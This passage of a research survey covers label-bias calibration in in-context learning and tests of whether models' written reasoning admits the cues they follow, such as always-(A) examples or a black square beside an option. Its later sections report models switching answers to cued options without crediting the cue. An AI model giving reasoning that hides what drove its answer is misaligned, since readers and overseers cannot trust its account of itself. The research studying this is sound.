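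Moving the cut-off doesn't change how the model ranks the reviews. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) warns that methods that only do this can fail when a model is badly misaligned with the task, because they can't change the direction of its decisions. For example, if a model scored unfavourable reviews higher than favourable ones, calibration would only change how many it got wrong.

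### Gains and losses with GPT-3

In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. They compared accuracy with and without calibration on the same five random sets of examples, without balancing the labels. The following results are for four examples, with the standard deviation between sets:

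| Task | GPT-3 size | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 175B | 61.0% ± 10.9 | 85.9% ± 1.3 |
| Question types (6 classes) | 175B | 60.2% ± 7.6 | 69.7% ± 1.4 |
| Film reviews | 2.7B | 59.1% ± 10.2 | 79.9% ± 7.8 |
| Film reviews | 175B | 93.6% ± 3.3 | 94.3% ± 1.0 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 175B | 58.7% ± 11.9 | 60.4% ± 8.1 |
| Fact retrieval | 175B | 62.0% ± 2.4 | 61.8% ± 2.9 |
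| Departure dates in travel requests | 13B | 98.0% ± 0.6 | 97.8% ± 0.7 |

On news topics, calibration removed almost all of the variation between sets of examples. Different examples had evidently shifted the probabilities without much affecting how well the model could tell the topics apart. For the smaller model on film reviews, most of the variation remained, so a shift estimated from empty inputs can't have been the only problem there.

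Calibration also helped with the tendency to repeat the label of a single example. On the 14-topic task, adding one example to the prompt made the smallest GPT-3 less accurate without calibration. With calibration, adding one example raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 61.6%. Zhao and colleagues saw accuracy drop this way on four datasets, and calibration removed the drop on three of them.

Calibration brought little or no gain where the model already did very well, or on RTE, where the largest model did poorly with or without it. With eight examples, calibration slightly lowered that model's RTE accuracy, from 66.2% to 65.5%. A failure like this may occur because the "N/A" estimate is wrong or because the errors don't come from a shift. Comparing calibration with the best possible weights, chosen using labelled data, can distinguish the two causes. Zhao and colleagues did this for news topics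 and found that contextual calibration came close to the best weights, so this kind of reweighting couldn't fix most of the remaining errors on that task. They didn't report this comparison for RTE.

### When "N/A" is not neutral

The content-free input used for calibration can itself introduce bias. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its answers on sentiment tasks towards "positive". Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the model's overall results.

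They also identified a bias caused by a dataset's subject matter. On a set of tweets with nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral ones, GPT-J assigned the two labels roughly equal probability when the input was random English words. When the input was random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. An estimate based on "N/A" misses this bias because it includes none of the dataset's vocabulary.

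Domain-context calibration builds its content-free inputs from random words in the unlabelled test texts. Each input has as many words as an average text. The method averages the model's label probabilities over 20 such inputs, then divides the probabilities for each test text by these averages and picks the label with the highest result. If the averages are 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", a tweet with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 gets 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 for "neutral", so the answer changes to "neutral".

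On three tweet datasets with a strong bias of this kind, GPT-J with eight examples averaged 50.8 without calibration, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with the domain-context version. Scores are F1 averaged over the classes and multiplied by 100. For GPT-3 the figures were 47.4, 49.8 and 61.8. Doubling the number of examples barely changed them, which suggests that this bias has little to do with label counts or order.

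*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem with two-part inputs, such as a question and a sentence that may answer it. When "N/A" replaces both parts, the two texts are identical, and a model may reasonably predict that one follows from the other. Contextual calibration then wrongly treats this prediction as bias and corrects against it.

Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs. It averages the label probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled cases and subtracts this average from the probabilities for each case. With two labels that add up to one, subtracting an estimate gives the same answers as dividing by it, so the difference from the other methods lies only in where the estimate comes from. Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, with one example per class. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

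| Task | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Question and sentence (QNLI) | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Whether one text implies another (CB) | 45.7% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |

Contextual calibration can help one model and harm another. It lowered the smaller model's score on QNLI by 24 points, but raised the larger PaLM 2's average over all tasks from 75.2% to 77.8%. With batch calibration, that average rose to 81.1%. About ten unlabelled cases were enough for a good batch estimate.

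Zhou and colleagues also reordered a single set of examples on RTE and found that, after batch calibration, the order had minimal effect on accuracy. At least on that task, order sensitivity seems to have been largely a shift that a new cut-off can undo.

### The assumption of equal classes

Batch calibration can introduce errors of its own, because the average over real cases reflects the true mix of labels as well as the model's bias. In an invented example, a model gives four reviews probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 for "Positive". The average is 0.80, so batch calibration labels the first two positive and the last two negative, whereas the uncalibrated model would label all four positive. This corrects two errors if the last two reviews are unfavourable, but introduces two if all four are favourable.

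The other methods also aim for equal probabilities, but on meaningless inputs, so a skewed test set doesn't distort their estimates in the same way. They can still remove a bias that helped because the prompt examples had the same mix of labels as the test cases.

This may be one reason why batch calibration sometimes lowered accuracy. With the larger PaLM 2, accuracy on recognizing duplicate questions fell from 82.6% to 79.6%. Zhou and colleagues offer a version for users with some labelled data. It multiplies the batch average by a strength before subtracting it, and picks the strength that works best on the labelled cases. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy by about one point. On MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, the gain was almost six points, so the full average was clearly the wrong amount to subtract there.

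Because calibration removes a known kind of error, it can also be used for diagnosis. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in computer systems, applies contextual and batch calibration in a separate experiment to test whether known label biases can explain extremely lopsided predictions. Guo and Yuan likewise treat batch calibration as a way to locate a bias and don't recommend it as a fix. For contextual calibration, they count a collapsed prompt as repaired if each of the two labels again receives more than 20% of the answers. Meeting that criterion shows that the model no longer gives one answer to everything, but random guessing would meet it too.

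### Different examples for every case

All these methods use one estimate of the bias for many cases, which assumes that the cases share a prompt. Many systems instead build a new prompt for each case from the most similar examples in a collection. The label counts and the last label then vary from case to case, and so does the bias. Repeating contextual calibration for each case adds three runs of the model per case.

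Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, obtain the estimate from the prompt itself. As the model reads the examples, it computes a probability for each label just before that label appears. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability:

surprise = −ln p(yⱼ | eⱼ, earlier examples)

Here eⱼ is the input of example j and yⱼ is its label. The surprise is 0.11 if the model gave the label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Tan and colleagues inserted new examples into a prompt on four datasets and found that the model's general preference moved further towards a label the more surprising that label was.

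Their method collects a set of these values for each example, with signs that show which label the example supports. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled cases, takes the values in order and outputs one adjustment per label. The method adds these adjustments to the logarithms of the original probabilities to get the final scores, so it still shifts the outputs, but by a different amount for each prompt.

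The comparison covered eight datasets, using three examples chosen by word overlap with each case. The "per case" rows show results when the estimate is repeated for every case.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual, per case | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Batch | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Batch, per case | 76.0% | 78.8% |
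| Surprise | 78.7% | 81.0% |

Contextual calibration lowered accuracy in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. It had a fresh estimate for every case, so outdated estimates can't explain its failures. Surprise calibration has the advantage of labelled training data, but it also scored 1.3 to 1.9 points higher than another method that used such data to estimate a single fixed correction. Its largest gains were 9.6 and 14.1 points on MNLI, a sentence-pair task. On several other datasets it gained less than half a point.

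Tan and colleagues also noticed that their models' predictions tended to shift away from the most recent label, which they call an anti-recency bias. Always penalizing the last label, as the GPT-3 results might suggest, would make such a model worse. Calibration methods avoid this mistake because they measure the direction of the bias in each model.

### Measuring the bias that is left

Most of these comparisons report accuracy, which can rise while a model still strongly favours one label. Reif and Schwartz measured the bias directly, before and after calibration, on 279 tasks. Their ten models came from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families and had 7 to 40 billion weights, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. In symbols, their two measures are

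BiasScore = ½ Σ | p̄(y) − 1/n |

RSD = √( (1/n) Σ (acc_y − acc)² ) / acc

where n is the number of labels, p̄(y) is the class-balanced average probability of label y, acc_y is the accuracy on cases whose true label is y, and acc is the overall accuracy. RSD stands for relative standard deviation. Reif and Schwartz computed p̄ from real cases that they had set aside. If they had used "N/A", contextual calibration would have achieved a perfect score by design.

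The hypothetical model from earlier, which got 92% of favourable and 60% of unfavourable reviews right, has an RSD of 0.16 / 0.76 = 0.21 on a balanced test set. A model that always gives the same one of two answers has an RSD of 1. With no more than two examples in the prompt, the Llama-2 models averaged 0.6 or higher, and the base models around 0.9. With eight examples the RSD was still about 0.4, and using 16 hardly lowered it. On a balanced task with two labels, an RSD of 0.4 could mean 98% accuracy on one class and 42% on the other.

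Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all and substantially increased bias in instruction-tuned models. The domain-context version often helped, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and strings of random words are too unlike the inputs these models saw in training. They also trained small add-ons to the weights on 16 labelled examples per task. This improved performance the most and lowered the RSD, but raised the BiasScore.

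Their own method, leave-one-out calibration, uses the prompt's examples as test inputs. It removes one example, asks the model to label it using the others, and repeats this for each example. It then averages the probabilities within each label and across labels, and divides by the result as contextual calibration does. With 8 or 16 examples, it clearly outperformed both older methods on accuracy and bias, and almost matched the additional training. However, removing an example changes the prompt whose bias the method is meant to measure. When the last example is removed, for instance, a different label comes last, which may limit how well the method corrects for recency. On some tasks, accuracy still differed considerably between classes.

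Much of the remaining bias probably doesn't come from label counts. On 197 tasks with two labels, Reif and Schwartz varied the mix of labels among eight examples. The models were biased even with four examples of each label, and neither measure of bias got notably worse until at least seven of the eight had the same label.

### Calibrating prompts with one label

When all examples have the same label, calibration gives mixed results. *In-Context Fixation* applied contextual calibration to Pythia-1B on three tasks, all with 0% accuracy beforehand. Calibration raised accuracy to 100% on an arithmetic task and 60% on a dog-or-cat task, but left it at 0% on a negation task. Liu concludes that the arithmetic errors came entirely from label bias, and that calibration can't remove the remaining 40-point gap on the dog-or-cat task.

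The 40 points are the difference between 60% and a perfect score, which the model didn't reach with balanced examples either. In the study's main comparison, Pythia-1B averaged 56% on this task with four examples of each label, and the gaps reported for other runs imply 64% and about 80%. Compared with those figures, the loss remaining after calibration is between 0 and 20 points.

The perfect score in arithmetic may also overstate how well the correction works. If that test, like the animal test, contained only cases with the missing label, a correction that overshot and made the model always choose that label would also score 100%. Results for both labels would show whether this happened.

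The negation result is the clearest failure, but its cause is unclear. The correction may have been too small, or the model may not have distinguished the two answers at all. A comparison with the best possible cut-off, like the one for news topics, would show which. All three results come from one small base model.

Liu also explains why a related correction backfires with nonsense labels. The correction divides a label's probability by the probability the word would have without the examples. For a word like "foo", that second probability is almost zero, so dividing by it greatly increases the label's score instead of reducing it.

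### Answers without a fixed list of labels

Calibration requires the model's probability for every label. Someone who sees only the written answer doesn't have these probabilities, but could estimate them roughly by sampling the answer many times. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that calibration methods also require a finite set of labels, so they can't be used for most open-ended writing.

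Multi-token labels are a partial exception. Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, because the rest of the answer usually followed from it in their tasks. This can't work for "very positive" and "very negative", which begin with the same word. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version of contextual calibration that covers the whole label, but it still requires a list of the possible labels in advance.

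Bias is harder to correct when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. By the time it has written "so the answer must be (A)", the probability of "(A)" may be 0.99. If "(A)" had a probability of 0.60 when the input was "N/A", contextual calibration would give it a score of 0.99 / 0.60 = 1.65, against 0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025 for the alternative, and the answer would not change. Any bias from the examples has already affected the reasoning, perhaps through many small word choices, and the final probability mainly reflects that reasoning.

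Using "N/A" as the question doesn't provide a correction for a chain of thought, because the model would write about the missing question, and that text wouldn't correspond to any part of its reasoning about a real one. Researchers can still detect a bias by comparing the final answers with and without a pattern in the prompt, as Chua and colleagues do. That comparison shows how many answers changed, but it can't be used to correct any single chain of thought.

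## Prompts whose correct answer is always option A

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested how models that write out a chain of thought respond when the correct option in every example is (A), as in the quiz prompt about Mercury, Paris and the spider. Every answer in such a prompt is true, and only the position of the correct options is unusual.

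### The test and its first result

A researcher builds such a prompt by reordering the options in ordinary multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always comes first. If the examples include written reasoning, the option letters in it have to change to match. The model then answers a new question whose correct option is not (A), once after these examples and once after examples with the correct options in mixed positions. A chain of thought is usually sampled randomly, so a single changed answer could be due to chance. More (A) answers after the reordered examples, over many questions, show that the model responded to the pattern.

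According to Chua and colleagues, the always-(A) examples led models to write reasoning that justified (A) on the new question without mentioning the pattern. On the photosynthesis question, for instance, a model might argue that plants take in helium.

The average effect was modest. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report that Claude 1.0, an early Anthropic model, lost 4.7 percentage points of accuracy with chain of thought.

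A loss of accuracy can understate how far a model has moved towards (A), because some of the new (A) answers may replace other wrong answers. The following figures are invented, for 100 four-option questions whose correct answer is never (A):

| Examples | Correct | Answered (A) | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed positions | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Always (A) | 56 | 31 | 13 |

Accuracy falls by only 4 points, although the share of (A) answers rises by 19. With two options, this gap disappears because every wrong answer is an (A).

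Every example in an always-(A) prompt has the same label. In Liu's experiments, small base models almost always repeated a label when it was the only one in the prompt. The much smaller effect in Claude could be due to its size, its training as an assistant or the written reasoning. The reasoning is the easiest of these to test, because the same model can answer with and without it.

### Five ways of asking the same questions

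Radhakrishnan and colleagues made this comparison with a model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3 and trained further on human feedback. They were testing whether breaking a question into smaller ones makes a model's written reasoning more faithful. They used 300 questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts; StrategyQA, which leaves the reasoning steps implicit in the question; OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science; and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. HotpotQA and StrategyQA had only two options per question.

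The model answered questions under five conditions. In the zero-shot condition, it saw no examples, and in the few-shot condition, it saw 14 examples with answers but no reasoning. In the chain-of-thought condition, the same 14 examples included reasoning. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate prompt that didn't contain the original question, then used the collected answers to choose an option.

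For the always-(A) test, the researchers moved the correct option of every example to (A) and adjusted the reasoning to match. For instance, if an example went through the options one by one, its subquestions followed the new order. The researchers measured the change in accuracy only on questions whose correct answer was not (A).

| Way of prompting | Ordinary accuracy, all questions | Change with always-(A) examples (points) |
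|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 72.8% | not applicable |
| Few-shot, answers only | 79.7% | −7.1 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −1.2 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | −2.8 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | +2.1 |

The pattern had no strong effect on any of the three methods with written reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the gain for factored decomposition is noise. The gain was unexpectedly large on OpenBookQA, and there is no obvious reason for the pattern to help on questions where it points to a wrong option.

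The differences between the three methods could also be noise. If about 750 of the 1,200 questions remained after the researchers removed those with the answer (A), the standard error of each change would be around two points, or somewhat less because both conditions used the same questions. The 7.1-point loss without reasoning is more than three times that. With chain of thought, the measured loss was 1.2 points, so the true loss could easily be zero, but it could also be close to the 4.7 points in the original study.

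The few-shot figure is slightly inconsistent with the paper's combined score for always-(A) and another test, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For the three methods with reasoning, the combined score is the average of the two results. For few-shot prompts, that average would be a loss of 11.9 points, but the paper gives 10.5. If the suggested-answer result and the combined score are correct, the always-(A) loss was only 4.4 points, and the advantage of written reasoning is less certain.

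Written reasoning didn't protect this model from biased prompts in general. In the suggested-answer test, where the user wrote "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option, accuracy fell by 16.6 points for few-shot prompts, 21.3 for chain of thought, 29.1 for chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 for factored decomposition. Reasoning may have helped against always-(A) prompts because working through a question gives the model a reason for its choice, which a repeated letter doesn't, whereas the model can treat a user's opinion as evidence in its reasoning.

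### Why the results may differ

Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the effect may be smaller partly because they used a later Claude model and different questions. They also presented the examples as a conversation in which the assistant had already answered (A) 14 times, while Turpin and colleagues put all the examples on the user's side. They consider the two-option questions the most important difference, since removing those with the answer (A) left only half of each set. They advise against comparing their figures directly with the earlier ones.

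The number of options alone doesn't obviously explain a smaller loss. With two options, every additional (A) on the remaining questions lowers accuracy, so the same shift towards (A) should lower it at least as much as with four options.

Difficulty seems a more likely reason. Turpin and colleagues used tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because language models found them difficult. Chua and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 with chain of thought answered 58.6% of BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly, compared with 77.0% on OpenBookQA. A letter pattern has more influence when the model is unsure, as do label counts in medical images and the order of examples in Subj. An easy way to test this explanation would be to group each study's questions by how often the model answers them correctly with mixed examples.

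GPT-3.5 barely responded to the pattern. In Appendix D, Chua and colleagues list "Answer is Always A" among the biases that did not affect gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 enough to be useful in their evaluation. They give no figure, so the effect may have been small rather than absent. The model did respond to another accidental pattern. Placing a black square next to the correct options in the examples raised its rate of choosing a marked wrong option by 52 points.

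### Letters that a model already prefers

A model may favour or avoid (A) before it sees any examples, and this can affect the result in either direction. Zheng and colleagues measured such selection bias in 20 models. They moved the correct option of every question in MMLU to the same position and gave the models no examples. A model without selection bias would score about the same in each column:

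| Model | Original positions | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |

The differences can reverse a ranking of models. Llama-30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5 with the original positions but 3 points ahead when every correct answer was moved to A. On 1,000 questions with correct answers split evenly among A, B, C and D, llama-30B answered A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 answered C 32.3% of the time and A 22.5%. An always-(A) pattern would therefore strengthen an existing preference in llama-30B and work against a slight one in GPT-3.5.

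Not all models prefer the first letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* moved the correct answers of a teaching exam through the four positions and found that some models avoided D without clearly favouring A.

Zheng and colleagues measure the bias as the standard deviation of the model's recall across the correct answer letters, which is zero if the model does equally well on all of them. On MMLU, adding five ordinary examples to the prompt lowered it from 8.5 points to 4.5 for llama-30B, but raised it from 5.3 to 7.5 for vicuna-v1.3-7B.

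The examples also changed which letters the models preferred. Llama-30B disfavoured C with no examples but favoured it with five. The examples came from the benchmarks' development sets, and nobody had arranged their correct options in one position. However, all questions within a task had the same examples, so any accidental pattern in their answers would have affected the whole task. Simply adding examples can apparently change a model's letter preference, perhaps because the prompt becomes longer or the format clearer.

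*Lost in the Logic* (2024) found a similar change in GPT-3.5 on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Each question appeared five times, with the correct answer at a different letter each time. In some prompts with examples, the model was right 30% of the time when the answer was (E) and 17% when it was (A), and the strength of the preference varied with the number of examples. Comparing an always-(A) prompt with a prompt without examples would therefore mix the effect of the pattern with the effect of adding examples.

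### Separating the pattern from the preference

The most important control is a matched prompt with the same questions, reasoning and order of examples, in which the correct options are spread evenly over the letters. The two prompts then differ only in the positions of the options and the letters that refer to them. Repeating the test with other letters shows whether the model follows any such pattern or responds to (A) in particular. In the following invented results, the test questions have four options, and each letter is correct equally often:

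| Examples | Answered (A) | Answered (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 15% | 30% |
| Always (A) | 27% | 24% |
| Always (C) | 11% | 44% |

Always-(A) examples raise the share of (A) answers by 12 points over the matched prompt, to 27%. Always-(C) examples have a similar effect, raising the share of (C) answers by 14 points to 44%. Looking only at the final shares would obscure this similarity, and 27% would seem harmless because it is close to the correct share of 25%.

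*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tests commercial models on medical questions, using option B instead of A to avoid any special preference for the first option. Each prompt has three examples. In the control condition, the examples' correct answers keep their original, random positions. In the other two conditions, they are always at B, and the correct answer to the new question is at B in one condition and elsewhere in the other. If the model follows the pattern, its accuracy should rise when the new answer is at B and fall when it isn't. The study also counts how many answers move to B relative to the control, so a general preference for B doesn't count as a response to the pattern.

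However, a pattern of only three examples is weak. With four options, three randomly placed correct answers all fall at B in one prompt out of 64, on average. For five examples the chance is one in 1,024, and for 14 it is about one in 268 million. A model that ignores a pattern of three might still follow a longer one.

Matched prompts don't reveal whether a model has learned to write the letter A or to choose the first option. Shuffling the letters can separate the two, as it does for selection bias. Suppose that in every example the correct option comes first, but its letter varies, and the new question is:

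```
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
(C) Helium  (A) Neon  (B) Carbon dioxide    Answer:
```

Suppose the letters in a test question are shuffled so that the first option is labelled (C), and the correct answer is (B). If the examples always list the correct option first, a model that has learned to choose the first option will answer (C). If the examples instead always label the correct option A but vary its place in the list, a model that has learned to write that letter will answer (A). The comparison prompts also need shuffled letters, because the unusual format can reduce accuracy by itself. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters without giving any examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

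Their results suggest that selection bias comes mainly from the option letters. Shuffling the letters left the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's recalls almost unchanged, at 5.1 points compared with 5.5, while removing them reduced it to 1.0. Using other symbols, such as numbers or lower-case letters, didn't remove the bias, and neither did asking for a chain of thought, which left the standard deviation at 4.5 points. But removing the letters also changes how the model answers, since it then has to write out an option instead of giving its letter. In llama-2-13B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias, from 7.5 to 9.6 points. Letters and positions can therefore both matter, and a pattern in answer positions could bias the model through either.

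When the model answers directly, its probabilities allow a finer separation. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter is the product of a preference for that letter and a judgement of the option next to it. With two options, the log-odds are then a sum:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = letter preference + content preference

Swapping the two options reverses the sign of the content preference but doesn't change the letter preference. The average over both orders is therefore the letter preference, and half the difference is the content preference. The researchers use the estimated letter preference to correct the model's answers. When they estimated it from 5% of the MMLU questions, the standard deviation of llama-30B's recalls fell from 8.5 to 3.6 points.

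The same calculation could measure a learned pattern, if one applied it after matched examples and again after always-(A) examples. The probabilities below are invented, for a single question:

| Examples | P(A), correct option first | P(A), correct option second | Letter preference | Content preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Always (A) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.66 |

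The pattern has added 0.85 to the preference for A but hardly changed the judgement of the two options. When the correct option is second, that increase is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The calculation assumes that letter and content preferences are independent, and like calibration, it doesn't work for a chain of thought.

### Reruns on newer models

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the test on newer models, using some of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks from the original study. In their examples, the correct answer was always the first option. They compared ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning models, which are further trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning models included OpenAI's o4-mini, a Gemini model and smaller models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning.

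For each question, the researchers compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it did not. The difference was moderate, and reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others. This is closer to the result of Turpin and colleagues than to the near-absence of an effect in GPT-3.5. Since the tasks came from the same collection, the finding also fits the explanation that difficulty matters.

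However, this accuracy gap may not come entirely from the few-shot examples, because a model that already preferred the first option would show a gap even after balanced examples. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-30B scored 27 points higher on MMLU when every correct answer was at A than when every one was at D.

In another part of the study, Balasubramanian and colleagues did make the necessary comparison, testing models that can read images with no examples, 25 unbiased examples or 25 biased ones. The models had to judge which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. The biases included the order of the two options, as well as hints and marks on the answer. Many of the accuracy gaps were significant even without examples. Biased examples widened the gaps in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, but did not widen them by a statistically significant amount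 in the others.

These results combine all the types of bias, so they don't show how much a pattern in option order contributed. They do show that a gap after biased examples doesn't prove that the examples caused it. The results of Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that written reasoning protects against such patterns, which would make the increase in the reasoning models surprising.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original always-(A) test on models released in 2026. The most informative experiment on newer models would compare prompts whose example answers are always (A), always (C), or spread evenly across the options, using the same difficult questions with and without written reasoning.

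## Whether models report the patterns they follow

When the answer to every example was (A), models didn't mention the pattern in their reasoning, so the reasoning would have misled anyone who read it to find out why a model chose (A). Researchers can detect this kind of omission only if they already know what caused an answer. They add an influence to the prompt themselves, check that it changed the answer, and look for it in the reasoning.

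### Measuring what the reasoning leaves out

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, call such an added influence a cue. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once with the cue and once without, and writes out its reasoning both times. The researchers keep the question only if the model chose another option without the cue and the cued option with it. A second language model, GPT-4o, then judges whether the reasoning credits the cue:

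verbalization rate = switched answers that credit the cue / all switched answers

Reasoning counts as verbalizing a cue only if it presents the cue as a reason for the answer. Suppose the prompt says that a professor favours (B). Reasoning that gives the professor's suggestion as the reason for choosing (B) counts, but reasoning that mentions the suggestion and claims the model would have chosen (B) anyway does not.

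Some answers change by chance, and in those cases it is accurate for the model's reasoning not to attribute the change to the cue. To measure how often this happens, Chua and Evans put the neutral words "Please answer this question:" before each question. The models changed between 1% and 5% of their answers, so a cue has to change considerably more than that to be useful in this test.

The judge can also make mistakes. Changing its instructions changed the measured rates, although it affected all models similarly, and the researchers checked only some of the judge's decisions by hand. A model could also get a perfect verbalization rate by crediting the cue every time, whether or not the cue affected its answer. Precision, the share of a model's admissions that come from answers the cue changed, guards against this.

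The method also excludes questions where the model would have chosen the cued option without the cue, even if the cue made the model much more confident. Each model changes its answer on different questions, so comparisons between models are only approximate.

### A square beside the correct option

The cue most like an accidental pattern in few-shot examples is a black square, which Chua and colleagues used in 2024. The square stands next to the correct option in every example and next to a wrong option in the new question. The quiz from earlier could look like this:

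```
What is the capital of France?
(A) Rome  (B) Paris ■  (C) Madrid             Answer: (B)

How many legs does a spider have?
(A) Eight ■  (B) Six  (C) Ten                 Answer: (A)

Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
(A) Helium ■  (B) Carbon dioxide  (C) Neon    Answer:
```

As in the always-(A) prompt, the intended and unintended rules give different answers only on the last question. GPT-3.5 chose the marked wrong option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the prompt had neither examples nor squares. This difference is the 52-point effect mentioned earlier. Accuracy fell from 61.7% to 28.2%.

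Adding the examples may have changed some answers by itself, but that would not favour whichever wrong option the researchers marked. It is less clear how much the model learned from the examples, because a mark in the final question might make the model more likely to choose that option even without them. Chua and colleagues do not report testing the mark without the examples.

The researchers also read 1,040 answers that agreed with one of the nine biases they studied, from the original GPT-3.5 and two retrained versions. In the models' reasoning, they found no mention of seven of the biases, including the square, which accounted for 115 of the answers. They found only rare mentions of the other two, a user's suggested answer and a written argument for a wrong option.

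Only 55 of the 115 answers came from the original GPT-3.5, so its true rate could be as high as about 5%. All 55 agreed with the cue, but they aren't known to have switched because of it. Judging by the 12.5% baseline, about a fifth would have been the same without the square. In the other 40 or more, the square probably mattered and the reasoning did not mention it.

Another of the nine biases is closer to the unintended rules in ordinary few-shot prompts, because it adds no mark. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the result. The intended rule is to look only at the odds, so a bet with good odds was worth taking even if it lost. In the biased examples, every bet with good odds wins and every bet with bad odds loses, so judging by the result works equally well. In the new question, the two rules give different answers.

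GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer 47.6% of the time after these examples and 13.2% of the time after examples in which results and labels were unrelated. Both prompts contained examples, so the 34-point difference is good evidence that the model had learned from the pattern. The reasoning counted as verbalization only if it included a statement that the examples suggested judging by the result. The researchers checked 15 answers from the original model and found no such statement. With so few answers, the true rate of verbalization could still be almost one in five.

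### What reasoning models mention

Chua and Evans repeated the square test on MMLU questions with three reasoning models and seven ordinary ones. The reasoning models credited the square much more often. The table below pairs each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same developer and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is the switching rate multiplied by the share of switched answers that did not credit the square.

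| Model | Switched to the marked option | Switched answers that credited the square | Switched without crediting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4% | 0.8% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 25.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.9% | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, from Qwen (reasoning) | 15.8% | 17.1% | 13.1% |
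| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 3.1% | 42.2% |

Among the ordinary models, Grok-2 had the highest rate, at 3.9%. The gap between the ordinary and reasoning models is too large to be sampling error, but the order of the three reasoning models is less certain because each of their rates has a margin of error of five to seven points.

Chance can't explain most of the remaining cases in which QwQ switched its answer without crediting the square. QwQ changed 4.0% of its answers after the neutral words. Even if chance caused 4 of the 15.8 percentage points of switching, and QwQ never credited the square in those cases, it would have credited the square in only about 23% of the other switched answers, compared with 17% of all switched answers.

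The reasoning models compare less favourably in the last column, where silent switches were nearly as common in the Gemini and Qwen reasoning models as in their ordinary counterparts. The Gemini reasoning model followed the square more often than its counterpart and cited it in many of those cases, so its verbalization rate was higher but its rate of silent switches was only one percentage point lower. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had substantially fewer silent switches, mostly because it switched less often.

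Some of these reports are explicit. In one case QwQ wrote, "my analysis suggests (A), but the format says the best answer is (C)", and followed the format. The Gemini reasoning model similarly chose a marked option after writing that its calculation supported another.

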